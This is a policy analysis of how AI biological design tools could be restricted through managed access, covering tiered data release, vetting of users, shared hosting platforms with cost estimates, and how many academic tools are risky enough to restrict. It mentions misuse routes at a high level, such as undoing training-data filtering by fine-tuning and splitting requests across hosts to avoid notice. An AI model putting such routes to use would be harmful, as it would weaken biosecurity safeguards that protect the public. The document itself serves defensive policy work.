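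The team worked confidentially with DNA companies and others for ten months to develop fixes, and delayed publication until companies had widely adopted them. It then had to decide what to do with data and code that could help other scientists check the study but could also help someone evade screening. Some of the officials and biosecurity experts it consulted wanted everything published, while others urged restraint.

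Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the compromise, which sorts the material into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Researchers apply through IBBIS, the biosecurity nonprofit in Geneva, and state their identity, affiliation and intended use. An expert committee reviews each request. Before receiving the material, successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose it. The journal *Science* accepted this arrangement, and Microsoft Research believes it was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for hazardous information.

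Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay indefinitely for storage, distribution and running the programme. The plan also allows IBBIS to declassify material once the risk has passed, and provides for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue. An academic laboratory whose grant is about to end would need much the same provisions.

Microsoft Research doesn't give the size of the endowment, but a rough formula shows what a similar one might cost:

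endowment = yearly cost ÷ share of the endowment spent each year

If an endowment spends 4% of its value a year, it has to be 25 times the yearly cost. Vetting 40 applicants for a level 4 model came to $4,320 a year in the earlier estimate, so it would need an endowment of $108,000. Vetting 1,000 applicants with AI help would need an endowment of about $690,000. Also hosting the small protein model, with one month of engineering a year, would add about $356,000 to the endowment.

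A funder could probably justify $108,000 for a few dangerous models, but would struggle to do it for hundreds. IBBIS's programme is also cheaper to run than an API because it distributes files and doesn't have to keep a model working. After it has distributed the files, the programme relies on the signed agreement.

### AlphaFold3's server and the protest against it

Google DeepMind could easily afford to host AlphaFold3, but its access policy still caused a dispute. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 with pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps, instead of working code. The signatories of the open letter mentioned earlier objected to the server's limits and, according to Rivera, to the fact that even the peer reviewers had been unable to get the code.

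The limit of ten jobs a day that critics found inadequate was generous by academic standards, at about 30 times the free allowance at Tamarind Bio. If 500 people each ran ten jobs a day on the small protein model from the cost estimates, at five minutes a job, the GPU time would cost about $266,000 a year. Few users would submit that many jobs every day, and AlphaFold3's computing needs differ. Still, a laboratory that matched the ten-job limit could face a bill larger than a typical grant, and users might still object that the limit was too low.

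In November 2024 Google DeepMind began letting noncommercial users request the weights. Those users could then run as many jobs as their own computers allowed. The company no longer had to pay for the computing, but it also could no longer see what they were doing. The protest probably influenced the decision to share the weights, although the company may already have planned some wider release.

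The company pays for the server and decides who gets the weights. Its affiliation check is a weak biosecurity measure because it excludes a vaccine developer at a small company and admits a university employee with bad intentions. Carter and Butchello note that companies often consider misuse when they restrict access, but companies also have products to protect. A university group wouldn't need to exclude companies for biosecurity and could use NTI's broader checks instead of an affiliation check.

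### A filtered version of ESM3

EvolutionaryScale pays for the API to its full protein model, ESM3. Academics can download a smaller version, ESM3-open, which the company does not need to keep overseeing.

Rivera reports that EvolutionaryScale made ESM3-open safer before releasing it by removing training sequences that resembled potentially concerning proteins, including proteins found only in viruses. The company also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins. The model's general performance hardly declined, but it was much worse than a comparable version trained on unfiltered data at predicting how well viral proteins work.

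A university group could do the same with a small model, publishing a filtered version for most people and keeping the full version for a few vetted virologists. If training costs about $10,000, as it did for RoseTTAFold, a second training run would cost less than a year of checking 1,000 applicants by hand. The group would then have far fewer applicants to check. It could also publish the filtered version normally, which might satisfy colleagues and a tenure committee.

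Filtering training data works only if the tool's harmless uses don't depend on the removed data. Most users of a general protein model lose very little, but a model built to predict viral evolution would be useless without data on viruses. Users can also undo the filtering by fine-tuning, as researchers did with Evo 2, and Rivera argues that filtering is effective only alongside access controls.

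### OpenAI's checks on GPT-Rosalind users

OpenAI has the most elaborate public scheme of these companies. Its language model for life sciences research, GPT-Rosalind, is broader than a typical biological design tool but has some similar abilities. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a test in which the model predicted what RNA sequences do and wrote new ones. The best of ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts on prediction and around the 84th on writing.

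The model launched in April 2026 for selected business customers in the US. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) names the drug companies Amgen and Moderna among them. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, to qualify during this research preview an organisation had to do research with a clear public benefit and have controls against misuse by insiders. It also needed strict computer security and a named person accountable for safety. The person who submitted the form had to pass a government ID check.

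A professor with six students doesn't have the departments that Amgen already has for most of this. OpenAI widened access in stages. In May it began sponsoring developers of defences against biological threats, and its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* invited academic and nonprofit teams to apply. In September OpenAI opened the main programme to eligible organisations worldwide. On October 15, six months after the launch, its *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* set out a separate plan for academic laboratories.

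OpenAI charges commercial customers for GPT-Rosalind but sponsors academic and biodefence users. The academic plan is narrower than the commercial one, as it covers only laboratories at US universities and excludes API access, according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Academics who wanted to connect the model to their own design software would need their university to get separate approval.

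OpenAI vets the customer organisation or laboratory, and its administrator or lead scientist then controls which members can use the model. A university email address isn't enough to get access, because approval for one laboratory doesn't cover the rest of the university.

An academic host could save a lot of work by reviewing laboratories instead of individual users. Suppose 1,000 users belong to 100 laboratories, and a thorough review takes two hours. At the earlier rate of $54 an hour, reviewing every user would cost $108,000, while reviewing every laboratory would cost $10,800. The host would have to trust each lead scientist to choose users carefully and remove those who leave. It could make that trust more reasonable by suspending the whole laboratory if someone shared a password.

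OpenAI also offers two levels of approval. The "Discovery" level covers everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments, and the "Research" level covers frontier biology. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly, which partly makes up for their lighter vetting, as in NTI's framework. Moving up to the Research level requires another review.

OpenAI explains these rules in its launch announcement and help page, but doesn't say there how many applicants it has refused or how long its reviews take. So it's hard to tell whether the scheme keeps out the right people, or what it would cost someone else to run. OpenAI can also spread the cost over its other products, which an academic laboratory can't do.

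### Evidence from universities

The most useful evidence would come from a university group that had kept a risky model's weights private and vetted its users for several years. None of the organisations above fits that description.

Carter and Butchello list the Jupyter notebooks on Galaxy, a shared website for running biology software, among services with checks similar to those they suggest for level 2. Academics can evidently run a service with a basic check on its users when they share the work across a large project.

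Galaxy faces much less pressure to get each decision right, though. Many of its tools are open, so an impostor it rejected could download the same software and run it elsewhere. The host of a closed model would have to check applicants more carefully and protect the weights from theft. Galaxy's records could still show how much staff time basic checks take and how often they block legitimate scientists, which nobody has measured for an academic biological design tool.

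## Who else could host the models and vet the users

A laboratory that can't run a managed access service alone could have someone else host the models, vet the users, or do both. The table shows the main options and how far each had progressed by late 2026.

| Option | Work it would take off the laboratory | Work it would leave | Who would pay | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated download on Hugging Face | Storing files, registering users, recording their agreement to a licence | Checking what applicants claim about themselves | Users, for their own computing | In use |
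| Commercial host | Servers, interface, upkeep | Setting biosecurity rules | Users or the laboratory | In use |
| Universities vouch for their own scientists | Checking individual users | Hosting, screening outputs, monitoring use | Universities and hosts | Proposal |
| One credential that several hosts accept | Checking people whom someone else has approved | Hosting, monitoring use | Not settled | In use for health data; prototype for models |
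| Platform that NTI wants to build | Hosting and much of the vetting | Preparing the model | Funders | Planned |
| US Department of Energy laboratories | Hosting and much of the vetting | Preparing the model | US government | Proposal |
| Secure part of NAIRR, the US national AI research resource | Secure computing | Possibly vetting outside users | US government and partners | In development |
| Platform from CEPI, a vaccine funder | Hosting and vetting, for vaccine research | Preparing the model | CEPI and its donors | Early development |

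With any of these, the laboratory still has to judge how risky its model is and agree not to publish the weights openly.

### Universities that vouch for their scientists

Feldman and colleagues based Know Your Scientist on the rules banks follow to catch money launderers. A bank checks who a customer is when they open an account and then watches their transactions. In the biological version, a scientist's university checks who they are, and the model's host watches how they use the model.

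Suppose a virologist wants to use a protein design model for work on influenza vaccines. She applies to her university, which confirms her identity and job, decides whether the project is legitimate and checks that she isn't on a government sanctions list. The model's host then admits her if it trusts the university. The host might trust almost any research institution with a small protein model, but might require the institution to have a biosafety committee and a clean compliance record for a model that designs whole genomes.

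Once a flu vaccine researcher has access, software compares her designs with known pathogens. Some will match, because parts of a flu vaccine resemble flu proteins. The host can hold those designs until a reviewer has compared them with her stated purpose. If someone who had applied to study mitochondrial genomes produced the same designs, the reviewer would investigate further. The host also looks for warning signs that build up over months. A person has to approve any suspension.

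A university that kept vouching for people who misused models could lose access for all its scientists. Feldman and colleagues also want hosts to share their lists of banned users and institutions, so that someone expelled by one host couldn't move to another. These penalties give universities a strong reason to check people carefully, but may also make them refuse anyone unusual. The scheme allows a university to sponsor an independent researcher, but it would be risking its own access for somebody who doesn't work there.

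Feldman and colleagues think hosts could start immediately, with existing institutions and no new laws. They are right that no new laws are needed, since a host can write these conditions into its terms of service. The simplest check could also start now. Many universities already let staff use their university login on outside websites, which confirms that they have a current account there. A host could accept that login for level 2 tools with almost no extra work for anyone.

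Judging projects is much harder to fit into existing structures, because biosafety reviewers may never see purely computational work. Someone would have to receive the requests, find a reviewer who understands the model, and answer the host's questions when a design looked suspicious. Feldman and colleagues leave whoever adopts the scheme to settle review times, appeals and the criteria for trusting an institution, which are some of the parts that take the most staff time.

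If a university received 200 requests a year and spent an hour on each, the work would cost $10,800 at the earlier rate of $54 an hour. A large research university could absorb that, but a small college might have nobody to assign to the work. Universities recover some administrative costs through the overhead they charge on grants, but the overhead rate doesn't automatically rise when they take on a new duty.

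Legal risk could worry universities more than staff time does. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Biology Research* terms require a customer to cover OpenAI's costs if someone uses approved credentials in violation of the terms and a third party makes a claim over it. The only exception is for government bodies that cannot legally agree to this, which may include some state universities. A university that signed similar terms with ten hosts would be accepting responsibility for what hundreds of its scientists typed into ten systems, so its lawyers would probably want to negotiate the terms.

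Feldman and colleagues point to the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls work with dangerous pathogens in the US, as evidence that institutions can do this kind of work. Laboratories must register and appoint a responsible official to manage access day to day. But the law requires them to take part, and the Justice Department assesses the security risk of each person. Know Your Scientist would start without a legal requirement or government screening. Feldman and colleagues suggest that US research funders could later make participation a condition of their grants, which would get institutions to take part but not necessarily solve the problem of cost.

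The scheme could also cost a small host more than it saves in the first year. In the earlier estimate, vetting 1,000 applicants with AI help cost $27,632 a year. The host would save $13,160 of that if universities took over the first checks, renewals and follow-up questions, but it would then have to decide which universities to trust. If the applicants came from 150 institutions and each institution took two hours to assess, the assessments would cost $16,200 in the first year. A platform with 50 models could assess each institution once for all of them, so Know Your Scientist makes much more sense for a shared host than for a laboratory on its own.

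As of July 2026, Marshall and colleagues found that neighbouring fields already verified users through their institutions but that nobody had done so systematically for AI biosecurity.

### Approving a scientist once

Scientists who use several restricted tools could have to prove who they are to each host separately. The All of Us Research Program, a US government project that links people's genomes to their medical histories, avoids repeated checks within its own collection with what Rivera calls a "passport" model.

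Anyone can see the programme's public data. To see more detailed data about individuals, a researcher has to meet four conditions:

- their institution signs a contract accepting responsibility for its users
- they complete training and pass an exam
- they agree to a code of conduct
- they create a separate workspace and write a description for each new project

Researchers request access to All of Us only once. They can then start another project by describing it, without waiting for the committee approval that dbGaP requires. All of Us also provides cloud computers for the analysis, which lets the programme see some of how people use the data.

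A passport would suit models at levels 2 and 3, where the host mostly needs to know who the user is and whether they do relevant science. Level 4 requires evidence of a specific project, so a passport would cover only part of the check. Project descriptions are easy to fake if nobody reads them before the work starts.

All of Us is also a single programme with one set of rules, whereas a passport for biological design tools would have to work across many hosts that don't share a database or a manager.

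*Know Your Researcher Bio*, a hackathon project, is a prototype of such a passport. A human reviewer examines a researcher's evidence once and issues a signed credential stating what the researcher may do. The researcher keeps it in a digital wallet and shows it to each host. The host's software checks that the signature is genuine, that it recognises the issuer, that the credential is still valid and covers the request, and that it belongs to the person presenting it. The host never sees the original documents or the reviewer's notes. The prototype includes demonstrations for an AI biology website, a DNA order and a benchtop machine.

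A narrower version of the idea already exists for DNA. *Locus* (2026), another hackathon paper, describes a certificate system from the DNA screening service SecureDNA that lets biosafety officers approve researchers in advance for particular orders.

If 1,000 scientists each used five restricted models on separate hosts, checking them by hand for each host would cost $70,200 at the earlier rate of $14.04 per check, while checking each scientist once would cost $14,040. Scientists without a famous employer would benefit most from a single check, because they have to gather the most documents each time.

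A shared credential also makes mistakes more serious, because an impostor who fools one reviewer gains access to every host that trusts that reviewer. Issuers can limit the damage by making credentials expire after a year, restricting them to certain kinds of tool and cancelling them quickly. Even so, a cautious host would probably want to do its own check for a level 4 model.

Nobody has settled who would issue these credentials for model access or pay the reviewers. Universities could issue them to their own staff. Everyone else would need an independent issuer, perhaps a nonprofit like IBBIS, and hosts could share its costs. In the example above, the five hosts would each pay less than $3 per scientist.

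### Hosts that already exist

A gated download on Hugging Face is the easiest option for a level 2 tool. It falls a little short of NTI's suggested checks, because a form can collect an applicant's affiliation but someone still has to verify it. If the gate also accepted university logins, software could check most applicants.

At levels 3 and 4, a gated download leaves all the difficult vetting to the laboratory, which also can't monitor use afterwards.

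Commercial hosts run the servers and the interface for developers. Carter and Butchello list several that specialise in biology or chemistry, including Neurosnap, Rowan, Tamarind Bio and Levitate Bio. Others, such as Benchling and TeselaGen, combine design tools with software for planning and recording laboratory experiments. These companies didn't build their services to reduce biosecurity risks, but Carter and Butchello think their existing controls may help to do so. Taking payments and managing accounts already gives a company some information about its customers.

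The laboratory would need a contract that set out whom the company could admit, what it had to log and when it had to report a suspicious user, because the company could otherwise profit by admitting as many people as possible. Somebody would also have to pay the company. Charging users could exclude scientists with small budgets from a tool that would otherwise have been free. If the laboratory paid instead, it would again have to look for a grant.

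### A platform paid for by funders

NTI wants funders to pay instead. Carter and Butchello want them to fund cheap or free hosting for individual developers, and new platforms where existing ones aren't enough. They use "platform" to mean both the computers and the organisation that decides who may use them.

Carter and Butchello describe two kinds of platform. One would serve people with something in common, such as a funder or a research project. Its members would be easier to vet because the platform's operators would know who they were and what they were working on, so Carter and Butchello think it would suit the riskier tools. The other would be open to a much wider range of users and offer many lower-risk tools, with tutorials and tests to show which worked best.

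The second kind could attract laboratories that don't care much about biosecurity. It could bring a little-known tool more users and show its developers how many people used it, a figure they could cite in grant applications. The platform could also give journal reviewers full access to the code and weights. One participant in the NTI project suggested that journals should create or support platforms themselves, which would at least stop the journals from rejecting papers for using one.

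Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that a platform would be expensive to set up and maintain. A rough estimate suggests it would still be cheaper than having every laboratory build its own service. Suppose a platform hosts 50 models like the small protein model described earlier, and each is used for 1,000 hours a year.

| Yearly cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| GPU time | 50 models at $1,750 each | $87,500 |
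| Engineers | Two, at $150,000 each | $300,000 |
| Vetting and monitoring | One full-time reviewer at $54 an hour | $112,320 |
| Legal advice | 25 hours at $400 an hour | $10,000 |
| **Total** | | **$509,820** |

That is about $10,200 per model. A laboratory that hosted the same model alone would spend $39,850 in the first year and perhaps $14,850 in each later year, excluding the cost of vetting users. The platform saves money mainly because its engineers build the login, output check and logging once. But they would have only about two weeks a year for each model, so they might have to turn away tools with badly organised code.

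Larger models wouldn't raise the total much at this level of use. Replacing ten of the small models with ones the size of Evo 2 would add about $52,000 if each ran on one H200. Heavy use could raise it much more, because a single popular small model could cost over $100,000 a year. The platform would therefore need job limits or fees, as a laboratory would.

A national research funder could afford half a million dollars a year more easily than a university department could, but it is hard to find one that will pay it every year. NTI asked governments for the money in its slides for the National Academies workshop. When it published its framework in January 2026, NTI promised only to "explore the possibility" of building a managed access platform with technical partners. Yassif sounded firmer about the plan a month later, but gave no budget or opening date.

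Funders that sign the Bio Funders Compact, launched in June 2024, commit to reviewing a project's biosecurity before they fund it and to checking on it afterwards. A laboratory could learn early from this review that its model will need restricting, but the compact doesn't commit funders to pay for the restrictions.

### CEPI's platform for vaccine research

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international organisation that funds vaccine development, has gone further than most. Its *Biosecurity Strategy Implementation Plan* (2025) describes plans for a secure *data sharing* platform for its AI and vaccine design work by the end of 2025. Such a platform wouldn't necessarily host models. Carter and Butchello cite the plan when they say that CEPI has already committed to a broad platform for its biological AI tools, but the plan is less ambitious than that.

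CEPI's current project is much bigger. *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, by Carter and Olsen, describes a system of AI agents that would bring together data and tools for everything from tracking pathogens to submitting a vaccine to regulators. Users would have to pass stricter checks to use riskier tools and data. Carter, a biosecurity consultant at CEPI, also led both NTI papers. She and Olsen wrote some time after March 2026 that technical development was "just beginning".

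CEPI will have to control access to its system anyway, because it will contain human genomes, clinical results and companies' private designs. People who need full access will sign contracts with CEPI or its partners. Since CEPI will already have to identify its users, checking whether they should have a virus design tool should take less extra work. A university laboratory with one model and no confidential data would have to set up the same checks for biosecurity alone.

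CEPI could eventually host an academic's vaccine tool and vet its users, but it might also create work for the academic. Its guidance for award holders (CEPI, 2026) allows it to require managed access for tools or data that might be risky. A laboratory required to provide managed access would need either money in its award or a place on the platform. CEPI's 2025 plan included incentives for award holders who adopt safeguards, which could cover some of the cost.

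The platform depends on CEPI raising enough money for its 2027–2031 strategy. Devex's *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks* puts the total needed at $3.6 billion, of which CEPI had then secured $1.1 billion. In September 2026, CEPI (2026) announced pledges of $240 million, mostly from the UK and Norway, or about a tenth of the $2.5 billion it was seeking. Much of that money will go to vaccines first. An academic who designs industrial enzymes would also have little reason to expect a place on the platform.

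### US government computers

Rivera proposes that the US Department of Energy's national laboratories host high-risk models. The laboratories have experience with classified research and could give users different levels of access according to their institution and purpose. Hosting the models there would relieve academic developers of nearly all the burden, including protecting the weights from theft.

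Rivera would first have federal agencies work out which capabilities are dangerous, and if they never finish, laboratories won't know which models qualify. The proposal is also a nonprofit's recommendation, so the department doesn't have to act on it. The government is expanding its AI work more generally, and the US National Science Foundation has joined the Department of Energy in a federal AI programme called the Genesis Mission. But more computers won't help a laboratory with a restricted model unless it has permission to let outsiders use the model on those computers.

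The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is closer to what academics need, because its purpose is to give researchers computing, data and AI tools that they couldn't afford themselves. It began as a two-year pilot in January 2024, but Government Executive (2026) reports that it is becoming a permanent part of the NSF's work.

In September 2026 the NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR operations centre (Bruch, 2026). The centre will coordinate the organisations that supply computers and run a national website for users, according to the NSF's announcement. The award comes to $7 million a year, about 14 times the estimated cost of the 50-model platform. But according to *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, GrantExec's summary of the funding call, the award can't pay for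 research or new infrastructure, so the computers have to come from NAIRR's partners.

Congress also has not established NAIRR in law, so a future administration could close it more easily. MeriTalk reports that senators from both parties reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish it formally.

NAIRR Secure is the part that matters most for risky models. The Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health lead its development, according to Granted AI's copy of an NSF announcement. It is meant to let researchers work with sensitive data, and Rivera says it also has components for hosting high-risk models. Rivera wants it to copy the All of Us passport.

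A service like NAIRR Secure would protect the weights well. But a system built for approved researchers to analyse sensitive data wouldn't necessarily offer a public API. The developer of a gene therapy model would want users from companies and other countries, and NAIRR Secure would have to agree to admit them. Unless it also had staff to review their requests, the laboratory that built the model would still have to do so.

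### Possible hosts in the UK and Europe

The UK and the EU already have several of the services needed. UK Biobank, a large health database, has a committee that oversees applications and makes sure users are genuine researchers. In Europe, the Life Science Login lets scientists use one account, often their university's, for many research services. The University of Freiburg runs a European version of Galaxy, a platform where biologists can use design software on shared computers.

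Both also have public supercomputers for AI, such as Isambard-AI in Bristol and the EU's network of "AI factories". They mainly run researchers' own projects. Hosting a restricted model for strangers would need a different agreement, along with engineers to keep the service running.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* recommends that governments fund secure environments for hazardous data. Governments could also adapt those environments to host models. The environments would already vet and monitor their users, so adding a finished model would probably cost much less than building a separate platform for it, especially if its users were the same virologists who needed the data.

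### Whether scientists would trust a shared host

Carter and Butchello warn that scientists and developers in some countries could have difficulty using a platform run by the US government. Some might not want an American agency to see their unpublished designs, and others might not be able to get access. Feldman and colleagues want hosts to exclude organisations on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which includes several Chinese universities. A plant scientist at one of these universities would lose access because of where they work, even if their research raised no concerns.

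An international host could set its own rules. At a workshop in Nairobi that CEPI held with the World Health Organization in March 2026, participants wanted decisions about trusted users to take local circumstances into account. They also wanted representative, transparent bodies to oversee those decisions. This would help, but any host has to obey the laws of the country it operates in, and export controls may still apply to a US-developed model hosted abroad. Having hosts in several regions that recognise one another's credentials may be more practical.

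A credential like the one in *Know Your Researcher Bio* could help scientists who are afraid to identify themselves to a host, since the host would see proof of approval without the documents behind it. The issuer could also give the host a code instead of the scientist's name, and reveal the name only if a reviewer found serious evidence of misuse. The scientist would still have to trust the issuer, and a government critic, for example, might trust a foreign nonprofit but not their own university.

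More privacy also makes misuse harder to notice. Someone could send a few harmless-looking requests to each of five hosts, and only a person who saw all five sets of logs would understand what they were doing. For this sort of reason, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* recommends looking for unusual behaviour across institutions. Hosts could share warnings only about users they had flagged, which would protect most people's privacy but miss anyone careful enough to avoid being flagged. For level 2 tools, the easiest solution is an API that doesn't require users to identify themselves, which NTI's framework permits.

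A shared host also puts many models in one place. If the host loses its funding, every laboratory that relies on it loses service at once, and a single break-in could expose the weights of dozens of models. But 50 laboratories with one overworked programmer each would be easier to break into than one platform with professional security staff.

Laboratories can guard against a closure more easily than against a theft. They should keep their own copy of the weights and package the model so that it runs on any provider's machines. The contract should require several months' notice and name another organisation to take over, as Microsoft's arrangement with IBBIS does. A funder could also support two platforms. In the example above, the second would add another $300,000 a year for engineers, but the two could share a credential so that scientists are checked only once.

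## How many tools need managed access and how much it protects

A shared platform for 50 models would cost about half a million dollars a year, according to the earlier estimate. Whether that is worth the money depends on how many tools are dangerous enough to need managed access and how much harm the restrictions would prevent. A laboratory with a harmless tool can publish it without running servers or vetting users.

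### How the Global Risk Index rates tools

The most systematic attempt to rate the tools is the Global Risk Index, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published in 2025. RAND's count of high-concern tools, given at the start, comes from this index.

In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Zakaria (2026), who co-wrote the index, describes how the team chose those 57 tools. The team found 890 tools in the scientific literature, 196 by asking experts and 45 through targeted searches, for a total of 1,131, though Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107. It shortlisted 367 that might be among the most advanced, then picked 57 to cover a wide range of tasks, designs and misuse-relevant capabilities.

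It scored each of the 57 on those capabilities and on how mature and available the tool was. The combined score put 13 tools (23%) in the "Red" group, where the index recommends action. Another 15 (26%) were "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up, and 29 (51%) needed no immediate action. According to RAND, several Red tools can, for example, predict which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

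The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that 61.5% of the high-risk tools were fully open source. That is eight of the 13 Red tools, so reclassifying one of them would change the figure by almost eight percentage points. Availability also counts towards the score, so an open tool is more likely to be rated Red than a restricted tool with the same abilities. The figure may therefore overstate how often developers release dangerous capabilities openly.

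Even so, developers of the more dangerous tools don't seem to have been more careful than other developers. Chan and colleagues report that the index showed no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility, and that 47 of the 57 tools (82.5%) had at least one open component.

### Few tools have safeguards, but most don't need them

An older Epoch AI survey found that few biological AI models had safeguards against misuse. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025), which first reported the result, gives the share as "fewer than 3%" of more than 360 models. Bengio and colleagues cite it as 3% of 375 tools. Both figures amount to about ten models. The survey counted filtered training data, risk evaluations, refusals and access controls as safeguards, and found them more often on the most capable models, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold3.

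More than half of the models with safeguards in Epoch AI's newer survey were leading general-purpose language models. Only 1.4% of the other models surveyed, or about 17, had safeguards.

These percentages are less alarming than they sound because they cover every kind of biological model, including ones that predict whether a drug will stick to its target, and most of those models don't need a safeguard. It would be more useful to know how many of the *high-risk* tools have one. Outsiders can't work that out because, as *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* points out, Epoch AI keeps its safeguard data out of the public database and the Global Risk Index doesn't name the 57 tools it assessed. Someone with access to both lists could probably match them in a day.

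### An estimate of how many academic groups would be affected

None of these sources gives the number of tools at each of NTI's four risk levels, so the estimate here combines Epoch AI's newer survey with the Global Risk Index. Several steps in the estimate are guesses.

Epoch AI counted 1,196 models, including about 20 leading language models, which leaves roughly 1,175 others. Universities built "the vast majority" of the models it could trace. If that share is 80%, about 940 of the 1,175 are academic.

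The estimate treats Red tools as level 3 or 4, where developers have to vet users fully. The low figure comes from assuming that the 13 Red tools are the only ones among the 1,131 tools the index team found. That is 1.1%, or about 10 of the 940 academic models. The high figure comes from assuming that 23% of the 367 shortlisted tools would be Red. That makes 84 tools, or 7.4% of the 1,131, which corresponds to about 70 academic models.

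At level 2, users only have to register. NTI's example of a level 2 tool is a general model of protein or genome sequences, and Epoch AI classes 13% of its models as general-purpose. Removing the language models and the non-academic share leaves about 110 models. The high figure adds 80 tools, on the assumption that Amber tools belong at level 2 and are as common across the shortlist as among the 57 tools.

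| What the developer would have to do | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (level 1) | 820 models (87%) | 680 models (72%) |
| Register users (level 2) | 110 models (12%) | 190 models (20%) |
| Vet users fully (levels 3 and 4) | 10 models (1%) | 70 models (7%) |

The number of *groups* would be somewhat lower, because some groups release several models.

Training data offer a rough check on the number of tools that need full vetting. Epoch AI could identify the training data of 1,009 models, and 38 of them (3.8%) used the virus database GISAID. The same share of 940 models would be about 36, which is between the low and high figures for full vetting. However, some models trained on GISAID are probably harmless, and some dangerous tools use other data.

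The biggest uncertainty is how the index's colours correspond to NTI's levels. If the Amber tools belonged at level 3, the high estimate for full vetting would rise from 70 to 150. The 80% academic share is also uncertain. Companies build more of the prominent models, so it is probably too high for general-purpose models and may be too high for risky ones.

Even 150 is only 16% of the academic models. On this estimate, most academic groups would never need to run an API, though Rivera may be right that most would struggle to do so. Most of the groups affected could use a gated download with simple registration.

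The models in Epoch AI's survey came out over roughly 17 months, so the high estimate means about 50 new models a year that need full vetting. The 50-model platform could host one year's worth. If every model stayed online, it would need to host about 250 after five years, although many would be obsolete by then. The yearly number could also grow, since developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined, according to Chan and colleagues.

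### Deciding which tools are risky

The few risky tools have to be identified among hundreds of harmless ones, ideally without every laboratory needing to hire a biosecurity expert. RAND is developing an online calculator to help. Developers would enter a model's characteristics and release plans and get a risk estimate and suggested safeguards. RAND says the result won't certify that a model is safe.

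Training compute would be easier to measure, but it is a poor guide to risk. A US executive order from 2023, since rescinded, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological data if the training took more than 10²³ operations. Rivera notes that AlphaFold3, which predicts structures, exceeded this limit at 1.38 × 10²³. RFdiffusion designs entirely new proteins, which Rivera considers potentially more hazardous. Its training took only 2.14 × 10²⁰ operations, about 640 times fewer. A rule like this would mostly cover rich companies and miss university laboratories, whether or not their tools were dangerous.

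In RAND's latest proposal, *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (December 2026), Berke, Haydon and colleagues set out an "if-then" framework that links tools' hazardous capabilities to risk thresholds and policy responses. They argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools, and that current rules can't respond quickly enough when a new capability appears. The framework also includes steps that policymakers can take in advance.

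A hypothetical rule might say that if a tool can reliably generate viral genomes that replicate, its developer must vet users and its funder must pay for hosting. A laboratory could read the rule before applying for a grant and budget for it. But the rule would need careful wording, since this version might also cover a tool that can design only phages.

Someone would also have to test each tool against the thresholds before its release, which hardly anyone does now. Only 2.3% of the models in Epoch AI's newer survey had gone through a risk-related evaluation, and about two-thirds of those were leading language models. If the laboratories had to do the testing, it would be another cost their grants don't cover.

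### Whether managed access is out of proportion

Cost aside, Rivera objects that nobody has clearly defined which capabilities of current tools are dangerous. Some protein designers also argue that a design becomes a hazard only when someone makes the molecule. They add that most designs fail, so a malicious user would have to test many candidates in a laboratory.

Rivera also accepts much of the opposing case, agreeing that better tools could soon need much less testing and that catching a threat at the design stage would be more effective than waiting until someone has built it. Rivera concedes, too, that nobody can monitor or control a model after its open release.

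That permanence is the best reason not to wait. A developer who restricts a tool and later finds that it is harmless can still publish it, whereas a developer who publishes a dangerous tool can't take it back. But this reasoning could justify restricting almost anything, since nobody can prove that a tool will never be misused. A rough formula shows why the level of suspicion matters:

value of restricting a tool for a year = chance that it is dangerous × chance that restricting a dangerous tool prevents an epidemic that year × cost of the epidemic

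Suppose an epidemic would cost $1 trillion, and restricting a dangerous tool for a year has a 1 in 200,000 chance of preventing one. If the tool is certainly dangerous, a year of restriction is worth $5 million, far more than any of the hosting bills estimated earlier. If there is a 1% chance that it is dangerous, the value falls to $50,000, which might just cover hosting and vetting but not the time scientists lose. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the value is $500. These probabilities are invented and could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. But unless they are far too low, it is worth restricting only the few riskiest tools.

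The two sides agree about most tools. NTI wants most of them to stay open, and Yassif says in NTI's announcement of its framework that managed access can apply "in a targeted way to the most powerful models". Rivera thinks that the large majority of current tools don't need managed access but that riskier ones are likely to appear soon. They mainly disagree about whether a few existing tools, such as the 13 Red ones, are already dangerous enough to need managed access.

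*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded from the research then available that current language models and biological tools posed no immediate risk, but the evidence has since changed. Researchers have produced working phages from AI-designed genomes and got AI-altered versions of known toxins past DNA screening software. Language models are also making specialised tools easier to use. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet.

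Laboratory work remains a serious obstacle. In a randomised trial of 153 novices, access to mid-2025 language models didn't significantly improve their ability to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Newer models might help more.

Rivera's objection is therefore strong for the tools at levels 1 and 2. It is weaker for a tool that predicts how a dangerous virus could evade immunity, because someone who already has the laboratory skills might need only that prediction.

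### What managed access can't stop

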